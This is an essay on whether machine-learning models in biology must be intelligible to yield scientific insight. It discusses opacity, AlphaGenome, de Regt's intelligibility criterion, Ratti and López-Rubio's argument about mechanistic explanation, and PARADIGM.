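# Interpretability of machine-learning models as a condition for scientific insight in biology

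## Learned models in biology and why their opacity matters

A learned model is a mathematical function whose parameters a computer fits to data, whereas the builders of older models set them by hand. Biologists use learned models to predict a protein's structure from its sequence, a gene's activity from the DNA around it, or a drug's effect on a cell. Many of these predictions are accurate, but often nobody can explain how the model produces them. Philosophers, statisticians and biologists disagree about whether people must be able to follow how a learned model reaches its predictions before it can give them scientific insight. Such insight means understanding a natural phenomenon well enough to explain it and reason about new cases, beyond predicting it correctly.

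### Predicting gene activity from DNA

Nearly every cell in a human body carries the same DNA, but a liver cell and a nerve cell keep different genes active. Much of this control comes from DNA that doesn't code for proteins. Proteins called transcription factors attach there to motifs, which are short patterns of DNA, typically 6 to 12 letters long. The number, spacing and order of the motifs affect a gene's expression, meaning how much RNA the cell copies from it. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Biologists*, compare this arrangement to a grammar and add that most of its rules are still unknown.

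More than 98 per cent of observed human genetic variation lies in these non-coding stretches, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, by Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). Their model, AlphaGenome, takes one million letters of DNA and returns 5,930 "tracks" for human cells. Most tracks are rows of numbers along the DNA, each representing one laboratory measurement in one kind of cell or tissue, such as how much RNA comes from each spot or how accessible the DNA is there. To estimate a mutation's effect, a user runs the model with and without the mutation and compares the results.

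To train a model, the computer makes predictions with the current parameters, compares them with the measurements, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Let x be a DNA sequence, y its measured activity, and f_θ the model with parameters θ. Training searches for the θ that minimizes the sum of L(f_θ(x), y) over all training examples, where L is a penalty for the mismatch between prediction and measurement.

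A small error on the training data proves little, because a flexible enough function can reproduce the examples, quirks included, and then fail on new ones, a problem called overfitting. Researchers therefore usually keep some data out of training and measure the model's accuracy on those data, known as held-out accuracy. Avsec and colleagues trained AlphaGenome on three quarters of the genome at a time and kept the remaining quarter for validation and testing. On the held-out regions, AlphaGenome beat the strongest outside model in 22 of 24 comparisons.

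The value of such a score depends on which data the developers held out. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* that similar stretches of DNA can sit on different chromosomes, so a test region may have a closely related sequence in the training set. They also describe a deeper mismatch between training and use. Most training data of this kind come from measurements aligned to a single reference genome, so they cover many places in the genome but hardly any alternative versions of the same place, although people mostly want to use the model on altered versions.

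Enformer, an earlier model for the same task, predicts activity well across the genome but often gets wrong which of two people expresses a gene more. Cai and colleagues, who review this evidence, cite a 2026 preprint that found the same problem in AlphaGenome. The AlphaGenome team had not tested the model on personal genomes and listed prediction from them as a known weakness of such models. AlphaGenome did have some success with single variants that population studies link to gene expression. It scored 0.80 at telling increases from decreases, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection 1. The previous best model scored 0.75.

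### Deep networks and foundation models

AlphaGenome is a deep network, with many layers of simple units called artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, which are the network's parameters. A typical network has millions of them and the largest have trillions, according to *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024).

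In AlphaGenome, some layers respond to short local patterns and others combine information from distant parts of the sequence. Together they turn the DNA into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each position. Almost every predicted track is a weighted sum of these numbers. This last step is simple, but the numbers are not labeled with what they represent, and a single one may mix several biological properties.

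A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then applied to many tasks. Training often requires no laboratory labels because the correct answers are already in the data. For example, developers can hide a few amino acids in a protein sequence and adjust the model until it predicts them well. Researchers can then feed the model's embeddings into a much smaller model built for a particular purpose, such as predicting which mutations are harmful. ESM2 is a foundation model for proteins. Geneformer is one for cells, and its input for each cell is a list of genes ranked by expression.

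Training models to fill in blanks in a sequence has worked better for proteins than for the DNA that controls genes. Nagai and colleagues suggest this is because many different DNA sequences can drive the same gene activity and the letters that matter are sparse, so most of the training goes to predicting background. AlphaGenome was instead trained on laboratory measurements. Biologists often use it like a foundation model, though they don't usually call it one.

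### What makes a model opaque

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys had in mind computations too fast and too numerous for any human to check. Buijsman and Durán apply the definition to machine learning.

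Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, thinks that the definition has trouble specifying which elements are relevant. If a computation is divided into a few large steps, a scientist may well know them all, and the computation no longer counts as opaque. If it is divided into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Beisbart instead proposes that opacity comes in degrees, and that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

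The graded version suits deep networks better. It also fits the fact that their weights need not be secret, since anyone with the file can print them. But scientists who have every parameter still can't easily match the activity of the neurons to features they recognise in the data, as Beisbart and Räz (2022) observe in *Philosophy of science at sea*. In this sense, an opaque model, or black box, is one whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

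Opaque models are spreading into fields that used to favor interpretable ones. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of publications from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine-learning techniques and found 4.9 million that named at least one. They separated techniques for inference, such as linear regression, where each coefficient has a meaning, from techniques for prediction, such as deep networks. In the health and social sciences, predictive techniques are displacing inferential ones. Deep networks spread first, from 2015 to 2021, followed since 2022 by commercial models, which are opaque because their owners keep the data and inner workings secret as well as because they are complex. Naming a technique in an abstract doesn't show how heavily the scientists relied on it, so the count is better evidence of a change in habits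 than of a loss of understanding.

### Predictions, models and phenomena

A scientist who uses AlphaGenome may have correct predictions, an understanding of the model, or an understanding of how cells control their genes, and any of these can occur without the others. Suppose that a hospital ran all its samples from sick patients through one sequencing machine and all its healthy samples through another. A one-line formula could then separate the two groups by a quirk of the machines. Everyone could understand the formula, and it would do well on held-out samples from the same hospital, but nobody would learn anything about the disease from it. A biologist may also know very well how a cell switches a gene on but be unable to predict how much RNA will result. AlphaFold predicts protein structures with near-experimental accuracy without an account of the physics of folding.

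Buijsman and Durán draw the same distinction between explaining how a model reached its output and explaining the phenomenon it predicts. Few people doubt that the first kind of explanation is hard to get for a deep network; the dispute is over whether the second kind depends on the first.

### Mechanisms instead of laws

Explaining a phenomenon in molecular biology usually means describing its mechanism, the organised parts and activities that together produce it. Ratti and López-Rubio (2018), in *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with the restriction system, which some bacteria use to defend against viruses. When viral DNA enters such a cell, the cell makes two enzymes. The restriction enzyme destroys the viral DNA by cutting it wherever a particular short sequence occurs. The bacterium's own DNA also contains this sequence, so the modification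 enzyme attaches a small chemical tag, a methyl group, to the sequence there, which prevents the restriction enzyme from cutting it.

Anyone who understands this can reason about cases that no data set contains. For example, they can predict that a cell will cut up its own DNA if its modification enzyme is blocked. The philosopher Henk de Regt treats this ability to see what follows without exact calculation as a mark of intelligibility.

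Ratti and López-Rubio also imagine an earlier stage, when biologists have noticed only that the bacteria in which viruses fail to grow also make two enzymes. A learned model could use that correlation to make excellent predictions of which bacteria resist infection, but it would not show which enzyme cuts and which protects. To find out, biologists would have to stimulate or inhibit each enzyme and observe the effect. Such experiments, which change a part as a model specifies and check whether the predicted result follows, are called build-it tests.

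Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that a mechanistic explanation remains an explanation however much detail it includes, though added detail makes it harder to understand. They hold that a complete description of a network's neurons and operations explains its output, just as a full list of molecules and steps explains how a cell builds a protein. On this view, a black box has an explanation, but one that people cannot understand.

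Physics often explains by laws instead. An oar looks bent in water because of Snell's law of refraction, which follows in turn from the theory of electromagnetism. Biology offers few such laws, and Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, trace this to three features of living things:

- **Multidimensionality.** Organisms have a huge number of components at several scales. A mechanical model of the heart may describe blood flow well and still miss the effects of heart disease, because it leaves out changes in gene expression.
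- **Conditionality.** Living systems change their behaviour with their surroundings. A drug that works in a dish may not work in a patient, and the same stretch of DNA can drive a gene in one type of cell and not in another.
- **Emergence.** Some properties are hard to predict from the parts. Chemists knew the properties of each amino acid long before anyone could reliably predict the shape of a whole protein.

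Lawrence and colleagues argue that these features justify the use of learned models, which can work from observations without assuming a law. The same features also make learning harder. The data a model needs can grow exponentially with the number of input variables, and a model fitted under one set of conditions may fail under another. The complexity that leads biologists to use learned models also tends to make those models opaque, because a function flexible enough to capture thousands of interacting parts will tend to have more parameters than a person can survey.

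### Readable from the start, or read afterwards

Researchers can make a model more readable before or after training. A model is interpretable by design if its builders gave its parts a readable form or a biological meaning before training. Examples include a small decision tree, which is a branching series of simple questions, and a network whose builders assign each unit to a known gene or pathway. But building in the biology requires already knowing a good deal of it, and Nagai and colleagues note that knowledge of gene regulation is incomplete.

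Post-hoc interpretation is the attempt to find out what a trained model's predictions depend on. One technique is to change each letter in a stretch of DNA, one at a time, and record how much the prediction changes. This gives each letter an attribution, a score for its contribution to the prediction.

Avsec and colleagues did this for a mutation found in a form of leukaemia, a small insertion about 7,500 letters away from the cancer gene *TAL1*. In the normal sequence, no change within 40 letters of the site affected the predicted activity of *TAL1*. With the insertion, the scores highlighted a new motif for the transcription factor MYB, which laboratory work had already identified as the cause of the gene's activation. They also highlighted a second motif nearby, whose role is unknown. The MYB result agrees with known biology, but the second motif is only a hypothesis until someone tests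 it in cells. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Beisbart and Räz cite, warns that post-hoc explanations of black boxes are often unreliable.

### Where the disagreement lies

Researchers are split among four views of how much a model's opacity matters. Ratti and López-Rubio hold that biologists can turn a model into an explanation only if they can understand the model. The philosopher Emily Sullivan holds that an opaque model can give understanding as long as good evidence connects it to the phenomenon. People in what the statistician Leo Breiman called the algorithmic culture put predictive accuracy first and treat human understanding as optional. Many genomics researchers, including Nagai and colleagues, train a model for accuracy and then try to infer the biology from it.

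People who hold these views disagree on three questions. How can researchers test whether people find a model intelligible, and are the readable results true? Does interpretable structure reduce a model's predictive power? Do the interpretations researchers draw from a model describe the cell or only the model?

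## What it means for a model to be intelligible

Testing whether people find a model intelligible requires a definition of "intelligible". Several writers on machine learning have borrowed one that the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks developed mainly from the history of physics.

### De Regt's criterion for theories

In *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, de Regt argues that a theory, in one or more of its representations, is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without doing exact calculations (as described in Khalifa's 2017 review of the book).

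The kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules, is an example. When someone heats a gas in a sealed tank, its molecules move faster and hit the walls harder, so the pressure rises. A physicist who pictures this knows that the pressure will rise before working out by how much. The rise is a *qualitatively characteristic consequence* because it follows from the theory's central idea and concerns the direction of a change, not its exact size. *Without exact calculations* means that physicists can see roughly what will happen before they calculate it exactly.

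*Context C* covers the scientists' field, period and training. *In one or more of its representations* means that a theory is intelligible if scientists can use at least one form of it, such as a diagram, even if they find its equations baffling.

Lawler points out in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility* that de Regt presents the criterion as sufficient, not necessary. Scientists who can see a theory's consequences in this way find it intelligible, but others might find it intelligible in some other way, though Khalifa notes that de Regt describes none. Strictly, then, failing the criterion doesn't show that a model is unintelligible. Lawler also thinks that recognising consequences is a sign of intelligibility, not what it consists in. This is less of a problem for designing a test, which only needs a reliable sign.

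### Why it depends on the user

De Regt defines intelligibility as the value scientists place on the qualities that make a theory easier to use. Lawler lists visualisability, appeal to causes, and unification as the main ones, with simplicity and continuity among the others. A picture can show many relations at once, and knowing a cause can help a scientist trace a change to its effect. A unifying theory can let people reuse one pattern of reasoning on many problems, and a simple theory can give them less to keep in mind.

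No single quality on the list is compulsory, because a quality only helps people who have the skill to use it. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) gives an example from 1926. Physicists in Copenhagen and Göttingen believed they could understand atoms with matrix mechanics, an abstract mathematical theory that offers no picture of the inside of an atom. Most other physicists disagreed. Erwin Schrödinger held that people cannot understand what they cannot picture in space and time. De Regt's *Visualization as a tool for understanding* calls visualisation an effective tool but not a necessary condition.

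The relevant skills in biology are partly manual. Sabina Leonelli, whose work the same introduction describes, distinguishes skill in reasoning with concepts and theories from skill in handling organisms, instruments and experimental procedures. Some understanding in biology depends mainly on the first, some mainly on the second, and some on a balance of the two. A model that is intelligible to a statistician may therefore mean little to an experimenter, and vice versa.

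Anyone who calls a model intelligible should be able to say to whom. De Regt is mostly concerned with scientific communities, whose members share training. Intelligibility is therefore not a matter of personal taste, and a theory does not become unintelligible because one student cannot follow it.

### Whether intelligibility is only a feeling

Carl Hempel, the most influential philosopher of explanation in the mid-twentieth century, thought that philosophers of science should not concern themselves with notions like intelligibility. He defined an explanation as a logical argument that starts from a general law and the circumstances of a case and ends with the event to be explained. The argument's validity does not depend on who reads it. Hempel wrote in 1965 that words like "comprehensible" do not belong to the vocabulary of logic, because they "refer to the psychological and pragmatic aspects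 of explanation". On this view, a feeling of familiarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, and a biologist's sense of having grasped a model is not evidence that the model explains anything.

De Regt concedes that "the phenomenology of understanding has no epistemic function", but intelligibility as he defines it concerns skills, not feelings. In *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, he calls a theory intelligible if scientists have the skills to use it fruitfully. A law and a list of circumstances are not enough for an explanation, because someone has to judge which details matter, which to leave out, and how to connect the law to the case.

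Skills depend on people, but they are not subjective in Hempel's sense, because others can check them. The philosopher Michael Scriven made this argument against Hempel in 1962, remarking that examinations routinely test understanding. An examiner can test, for example, whether a student is able to say what happens to the pressure in the tank.

The feeling of understanding can mislead. Petri Ylikoski's *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* proposes measuring understanding roughly by the range and precision of what a person can predict, and adds that in science the person must also be able to explain it to others. The philosophers Peter Lipton and Stephen Grimm think the "aha" experience can guide inquiry, but both distinguish it from understanding itself. Grimm adds that the feeling's reliability depends on how accurate a person's background beliefs are. A test on human subjects should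 therefore ask people about new cases rather than how confident they feel.

I think de Regt's reply defeats the charge that intelligibility is only a feeling, but it leaves a harder objection standing.

An empiricist can grant that the skill is real and still say that explanations matter only as a means to correct predictions. Intelligibility would then be only a convenience. De Regt argues in *The Epistemic Value of Understanding* that science can't achieve its aims without intelligibility, but Khalifa finds that the book never makes clear what counts as an aim of science.

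Intelligibility is also different from truth. De Regt, in *Scientific understanding*, says the crucial condition for understanding is that a theory be intelligible, not that it be true, and he allows idealised and even fictional models. A separate criterion connects the theory to the world. Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and doesn't contradict itself. Khalifa doubts that this is strict enough, because a story invented to fit the facts could pass. Lawler adds that the account commits de Regt to saying that a mere correlation can sometimes give understanding, which many philosophers would reject.

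### From theories to models

For de Regt, a theory is a set of general principles that scientists use to build models of particular phenomena. Learned models don't come from such principles, so the criterion is useful here only if it applies to models themselves.

De Regt makes this extension in *Kelvin's dictum revived*, which deals with mechanisms in the life sciences. Lord Kelvin held that physicists understand a subject when they can make a mechanical model of it. De Regt rejects this as a rule for all of science but thinks it is partly right about mechanisms. Scientists understand a mechanism when they can see how its parts produce its behaviour, which they do by recognising the qualitative consequences of "theories and models" alike. Diagrams help because they show directly how the parts fit together.

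In *Grey-box understanding in economics*, Marcel Boumans explicitly replaces "theory" with "model" throughout the criterion, on the grounds that a fully detailed model of an economy is often too complicated to be intelligible. Economists do better with "grey boxes", models assembled from manageable modules, whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation.

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, apply the criterion to AI. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the function of every protein, and argue that scientists would still want to understand how it made its predictions. They regard AlphaFold as such an oracle, because it does not directly provide understanding but might help people reach it later. They choose de Regt and Dieks's account because researchers can use it in experiments to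 check what scientists can do with an idea, whatever method produced it.

For a learned model, then, qualitative intelligibility means that its users can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation.

### An activator and a repressor

Suppose that two proteins control a gene. An activator turns it up and a repressor turns it down. Let a and r be their levels, scaled so that 1 is the level at which each has half its full effect, and suppose that a biologist has this model:

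expression = 100 × a/(1 + a) × 1/(1 + r)

The numbers are invented, but biologists often use curves of this shape.

| Activator (a) | Repressor (r) | Expression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 9 | 1 | 45 |
| 9 | 0 | 90 |

A biologist who knows this kind of formula can see how the gene will behave without the table. Removing the repressor raises expression whenever some activator is present, because the last factor is largest when r is zero. The activator's effect saturates because a/(1 + a) approaches 1 without reaching it, so each further increase in the activator adds less. Without any activator, the gene is silent however much repressor is present.

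These statements also help the biologist plan. If r is 1 and the biologist wants an expression of 80, adding activator won't be enough, because expression stays below 50 unless the repressor falls. Someone who has never seen a saturation curve might have to try several numbers before noticing this, which is why context is part of the criterion.

Now suppose that an engineer trains a large network on thousands of combinations of a and r until its outputs match the formula's, so that the two models are equally accurate. The biologist can run the network and get 25, 50 and 45, but no weight in it corresponds to "saturates" or "always". The biologist has to run the network twice at each level of activator to find out whether removing the repressor helps there, and no finite number of runs establishes that removing it *always* helps.

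If the network has only two inputs, the biologist can easily run it on a grid of values and plot the results, which will clearly show the saturation. The plot is a second representation of the same function, and the criterion requires only one representation that people can use. But plotting doesn't scale, because 20 proteins with ten levels each have 100 billion billion combinations, and no flat picture can display them all.

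### Why simple and interpretable are different

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, examines the models that computer scientists consider easiest to read and finds no single kind of simplicity behind them, so we can't conclude that the formula is intelligible just because it is simple. Räz asks only whether people can grasp the function that a trained model computes, not whether that function is true of the world.

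In a linear model, the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. People can understand the model from this formula because each weight shows how much one input affects the output. A given change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so knowing how the model responds to changes at one point is enough to know how it responds at any other. A small decision tree is just as readable, because people can follow its branches from the top down, but its behaviour is less regular. It divides the possible inputs into regions and assigns one value to each, so its output can jump at a boundary, and its behaviour in one region can't be used to predict its behaviour in the next.

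Linear models and decision trees become unreadable in different ways. A linear model with 20,000 inputs still has a very simple form, and each weight still has a clear meaning, but nobody can keep all the weights in mind at once. A decision tree that grows without limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly, but by then it is far too large to follow, even though each question in it is still simple.

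Räz also considers multivariate adaptive regression splines, a method that combines the two approaches. It keeps the model small by penalising both the number of variables and the number of places where the function may bend. Simplicity here is a sum of these two quantities, and no theory determines how much weight each should get.

According to Räz, four things affect how readable a model is: how many inputs it has, how large it is, how irregular its response to a single input can be, and how complicated the interactions between inputs are. A model can do well on some of these and badly on others. A small decision tree, for example, may contain interactions among several variables and still be readable because each step is a yes-or-no question. Deep networks usually do badly on all four. For any particular kind of model, it is still possible to say clearly what people grasp and how, so Räz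 doesn't conclude that interpretability is meaningless.

The gene example shows why the simplest model may not be the most useful. With the repressor at 1, a straight line that matches the formula at a = 0 and a = 1 rises by 25 for each unit of activator. The line is easier to read than the formula, but at a = 9 it gives 225 instead of 45. A reader would also wrongly conclude from it that each added unit of activator always has the same effect.

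### Compression and dependence

Lawrence and colleagues treat qualitative intelligibility as one of three aspects of understanding that don't require a law-based explanation. They focus on how learned models help people understand biology and set aside how to make a model's inner workings clear.

Another aspect, information compression, comes from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. On his account, a person understands something better if they can generate more information about it from the same amount of stored information, or the same information from less. A table of expression at 100 levels of activator and 100 levels of repressor has 10,000 entries. Someone who remembers the formula can regenerate all of them, while someone who has memorised ten rows knows only those ten. The large network does poorly by this measure, since it may have more weights than the table has entries.

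The remaining aspect, dependency modelling, comes from Finnur Dellsén's *Beyond explanation*, which holds that a person understands a phenomenon if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. Understanding improves as the model becomes more accurate and comprehensive. The activator formula is a small dependency model in which expression depends on two proteins. Adding thirty more proteins would make it more comprehensive, but the biologist would probably get some of the new connections wrong. Dellsén accepts that accuracy and comprehensiveness can conflict in this way, and compares giving up comprehensiveness for accuracy to the ordinary scientific practice of abstraction.

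Dellsén doesn't require the dependencies to be causal. Lawrence and colleagues focus on those that experiments can establish, where an effect appears under certain conditions but not without them.

Their revised version, *Understanding Biology with Machine Learning* (2026), ties each aspect more closely to the design and use of models. Compression occurs when a model's built-in assumptions reflect biological structure and so reduce the number of hypotheses to consider. Qualitative intelligibility comes from turning measurements of thousands of variables into things people can grasp, such as clusters of similar cells. Dependency modelling requires a model to make the relations among a system's parts explicit enough to guide an intervention. The revision also warns that biologists often read too much into embeddings, clusters and attributions.

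This wording requires qualitative reasoning that is *accurate*, whereas de Regt's criterion requires only that a scientist recognise what follows from the theory, whether or not it fits the observations. The stricter wording suits biologists, who want to reason correctly about cells, but it combines the question of whether people can follow a model with the question of whether what they conclude from it is true, and the two need different tests.

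### Where the three come apart

Compression doesn't guarantee intelligibility. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. It might reduce the activity of 20,000 genes in a cell to 30 numbers and recover most of the original readings, but a biologist may have no idea what the seventeenth number stands for. Lawrence and colleagues apply Wilkenfeld's account to AI systems as well as people, so a network can do well by this standard while its users understand very little. Reducing the 30 numbers to two lets people plot the cells on a map, though the map may distort how similar the cells are.

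A compact, intelligible model can still get the dependencies wrong. Suppose the biologist can't measure the activator and instead measures a harmless marker protein, which the cell makes in exactly the same amounts. Replacing the activator's level, a, with the marker's level, m, gives a formula that is just as short and easy to reason with. It predicts expression perfectly in untouched cells. But a biologist who uses it to raise expression by adding the marker will see no change, because the gene doesn't respond to the marker. A build-it test would reveal the mistake, but held-out accuracy on untouched cells and a close reading of the formula would not.

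A model can also be accurate without being intelligible. A correct wiring diagram of a cell would have an arrow for every case in which one gene affects another. With tens of thousands of arrows, many of them in loops, no biologist could tell from looking at it what would happen if a particular gene were switched off. A computer could work out the answer, but the biologist would have to take it on trust. Dellsén wouldn't count this as understanding either, because the definition requires a person to grasp the model.

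## The view that insight requires a model people can follow

Ratti and López-Rubio hold that a model can't explain anything in molecular biology unless biologists can follow it, and that machine learning tends to produce models they can't follow. They start from the philosophers Carl Craver and Lindley Darden, who compare the description of a mechanism to a recipe. Someone with a good cake recipe can bake the cake and guess what will happen without the eggs. Similarly, a biologist with a good description of a mechanism should be able to produce the phenomenon or change it in a controlled way.

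### The argument step by step

At first, biologists usually have only a list of parts that might be involved and a rough idea of what they do. Philosophers call this a how-possibly model. Ratti and López-Rubio argue as follows:

1. If biologists can turn a how-possibly model into an explanation, the model is intelligible to them.
2. A model that is not intelligible to them therefore cannot become an explanation.
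3. Models with very many components are not intelligible.
4. Machine-learning algorithms predict better with more components, so their best models have very many.
5. Those models therefore cannot become explanations.

In their sense, a mechanistic model is intelligible to biologists who can use what it says about the parts to carry out build-it tests. These tests can confirm a finished explanation, because a wrong recipe will usually give the wrong result. They can also help complete an unfinished one, as with the restriction system. A bare list of parts doesn't show biologists how to make them interact. A correct layout with the wrong parts doesn't help either, since biologists won't know what to change.

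Ratti and López-Rubio also describe intelligibility as the ability to anticipate how changing one step of a mechanism would affect the others. They equate this with being able to use the model in experiments. The two are the same for a mechanism as small as the restriction system, but a biologist with a computer might get a testable prediction from a larger model without being able to anticipate the effects of a change unaided. The claim that only intelligible models can become explanations is most plausible if "intelligible" means usable, but the evidence that people can't follow large models is about their ability to anticipate such effects.

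### How people work through a diagram

The psychologist Mary Hegarty studies how people infer a machine's movement from a still drawing. Her *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (2004) describes an experiment in which people looked at a drawing of a rope running over several pulleys and had to say how one of the pulleys would turn when someone pulled the rope. All the parts of a real pulley system move at once, so if people pictured the whole system in motion, they should need about the same time for every pulley. But the participants took longer for the middle pulley than for the upper one, and longer still for the lower one. They looked at the pulley in question and at the parts before it in the chain, but not at the parts after it. They seem to have worked along the rope one part at a time.

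People who reason like this have to remember each result while they work out the next. Ratti and López-Rubio conclude that inferences about earlier parts fade as people move on to later ones, so nobody can reason through a diagram with hundreds of parts. The passage they quote in support, from Hegarty's *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning* (2000), describes a computer program rather than people. The program simulates a pulley system with eight parts, and its memory shares a fixed amount of "activation" among the parts it holds. It can reason from a part only if that part has at least 0.5 units. With 4 units in total, the program finishes. With 3, it works out the motion of five parts, then reads in two more and stops, because the seven parts have an average of only about 0.43 units each.

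Everything in the program's memory fades, but the later inferences are the ones that fail. People with low spatial ability also make most of their errors on the later parts. This correction barely weakens the argument, because either way the reasoner doesn't finish a long chain of inferences.

More recent experiments suggest an even tighter limit, that people can imagine only one object moving at a time. *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (Balaban and Ullman, 2025) reports nine experiments with 313 people, who watched moving objects and were asked to continue the motion in their minds. In one version, one or two balls bounced around and then vanished (Harvard Gazette, 2025). Very strong cues that the two objects belonged together eased the limit but did not remove it.

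Reasoning about cells, however, is quite different from reasoning about pulleys and balls. A person thinking about a pathway often needs to know only whether the amount of a protein goes up or down, which may be easier to keep in mind than a movement through space.

### PARADIGM

Ratti and López-Rubio's example of a model with too many parts is PARADIGM, which Vaske, Benz and colleagues introduced in *Inference of patient-specific pathway activities from multi-dimensional cancer genomics data using PARADIGM* (2010). It estimates which pathways are disrupted in a patient's tumour. A pathway is a group of molecules that interact to carry out a process in the cell. Laboratories can measure only some of these molecules in a tumour sample, and the algorithm infers the rest.

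PARADIGM represents a pathway as a graph. Each node stands for something in the cell, such as a gene, an RNA or a complex of several molecules, and can be activated (+1), normal (0) or deactivated (−1). Each link is positive if one node promotes another and negative if it inhibits it. A node's vote on its target's state is its own state multiplied by the sign of the link.

Suppose a protein has two activators and an inhibitor. If one activator is on, the other is normal and the inhibitor is off, the votes are +1, 0 and (−1) × (−1) = +1, so the protein is probably active. Other links pass on the highest or lowest state among several nodes. The algorithm combines these expected states with the patient's measurements to estimate the most likely states of the hidden nodes, though it doesn't always find the best overall solution.

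Vaske and colleagues found that PARADIGM gave fewer false positives than a competing method on data from brain tumours and breast cancer. But its output can be an enormous list that doesn't explain how a cancer arose. *Multi-omics Data Integration, Interpretation, and Its Application*, a review of such methods, describes a breast-cancer analysis in which 56,172 inferred activities differed significantly from the controls. On average, 103 of the 127 pathways had at least one component altered in a fifth or more of the patients.

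PARADIGM is still an odd example of an opaque model, because its nodes have biological names, its links come from a database that people compiled, and it doesn't try to discover new interactions. A biologist can check any single vote by hand. PARADIGM is hard to follow because there are so many votes, and because a plus or minus sign doesn't show how one molecule affects another. Deep networks are probably even harder to follow, partly because of the number of components and partly because their internal units usually lack biological names.

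### Why larger models often predict better

López-Rubio and Ratti (2019), in *Data Science and Molecular Biology*, support the claim about prediction with a standard result in statistics. A model's expected squared error on new data is the sum of three terms:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Bias is error from a model too simple to match reality. Variance is error from a model that changes too much when the training data change. One example is a forecast of tomorrow's temperature everywhere on Earth from today's weather-station readings. Predicting the world average for every place gives high bias, since it is much too warm for the poles. Dividing the Earth into 510 patches and using the average of each patch reduces bias. With 510,000 patches, bias is lower still, but each patch has so few stations that one unusual reading can change its forecast a lot. More data reduce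 variance, so researchers with plenty of data can use a more detailed model.

This explains why large models often perform better, but adding variables doesn't always help. An irrelevant variable increases the variance without reducing the bias. López-Rubio and Ratti extend their argument from more samples to more variables on the grounds that the two usually go together, but in cancer genomics they often don't. One of the studies they examine, on a rare kidney cancer, had only 66 tumour samples, while a human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Their claim is reasonable as a tendency but not as a law. Rudin also disputes that accuracy and interpretability generally conflict.

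### The Cancer Genome Atlas papers

To see whether biologists really give up explanation for prediction, López-Rubio and Ratti examined 43 papers from The Cancer Genome Atlas. This project ran from 2005 to 2016 and used large-scale sequencing and machine learning to study the genetic changes in many cancers. For each paper, they recorded the number of samples, the number of genetic changes associated with the cancer, the algorithms, and the aims. They sorted the papers by aim:

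| Group | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Main publications | Find out how the tumours are mutated | 6 |
| Main publications | Also place the mutated genes in known pathways | 10 |
| Main publications | Also sketch mechanisms involving a few of the genes | 15 |
| Comparisons across cancers | Identify patterns of mutation | 4 |
| Comparisons across cancers | Look for general mechanisms that several cancers share | 6 |
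| Comparisons across cancers | Develop algorithms | 2 |

None of the papers gave a full mechanistic explanation of how its type of cancer arises. López-Rubio and Ratti expected this, but machine learning may not be the cause. They did not compare these papers with cancer research that did not use machine learning. A full account of how a cancer arises is also a lot to ask of a single paper, particularly one from a project designed to survey mutations. López-Rubio and Ratti also judged the papers by a standard of explanation that they had already defended.

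In the 15 papers that sketched mechanisms, machine learning helped to reduce a long list of genes to a few that biologists could investigate. These papers could even count against López-Rubio and Ratti, who reply that an explanation built from a few genes leaves out most of the disease's complexity and predicts much less well than the full model. That is a loss, but the biologists may still have a correct explanation of part of the disease.

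### Whether the number of parts is the right measure

Ratti and López-Rubio define a model's complexity by the number of entities and activities that a person has to organise. But some systems with many parts are easy to follow. Hegarty describes an experiment in which people worked out how the gears in a row would turn. At first they imagined the gears turning one after another. Then they noticed that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions and used this rule instead. Someone who knows the rule can tell that the hundredth gear turns the opposite way to the first without thinking about the 98 in between.

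López-Rubio and Ratti accept that a model with only a few variables can be unintelligible if the relations among them are complicated enough, so the number of parts is at best a rough guide to intelligibility. That number matters more for cells than for gears, because the genes in a pathway don't all follow one simple rule.

Large numbers also cause a problem unrelated to memory. With two enzymes, biologists can block each one and then both, which takes three experiments. With 200 candidate genes, there are 200 single experiments and 19,900 paired ones. López-Rubio and Ratti ask how biologists would know where to start with such a long list. This is a better argument than the one from psychology, because writing things down doesn't reduce the number of experiments. But a model that ranks the candidates could help even if nobody understands how it ranks them.

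### Notes, modules and software

Scientists rarely have to keep a whole mechanism in their heads. In *Diagrammatic Reasoning*, William Bechtel notes that people can reason differently with a diagram on paper than with one they only imagine. In a study by Hegarty and Kathryn Steinhoff, some participants were allowed to write on the diagrams, for example by drawing an arrow on each part once they knew which way it moved. Only about half did. Among participants with low spatial ability, those who made notes made fewer errors than those who didn't. But participants chose whether to make notes, so the note-takers may have been better at such problems anyway.

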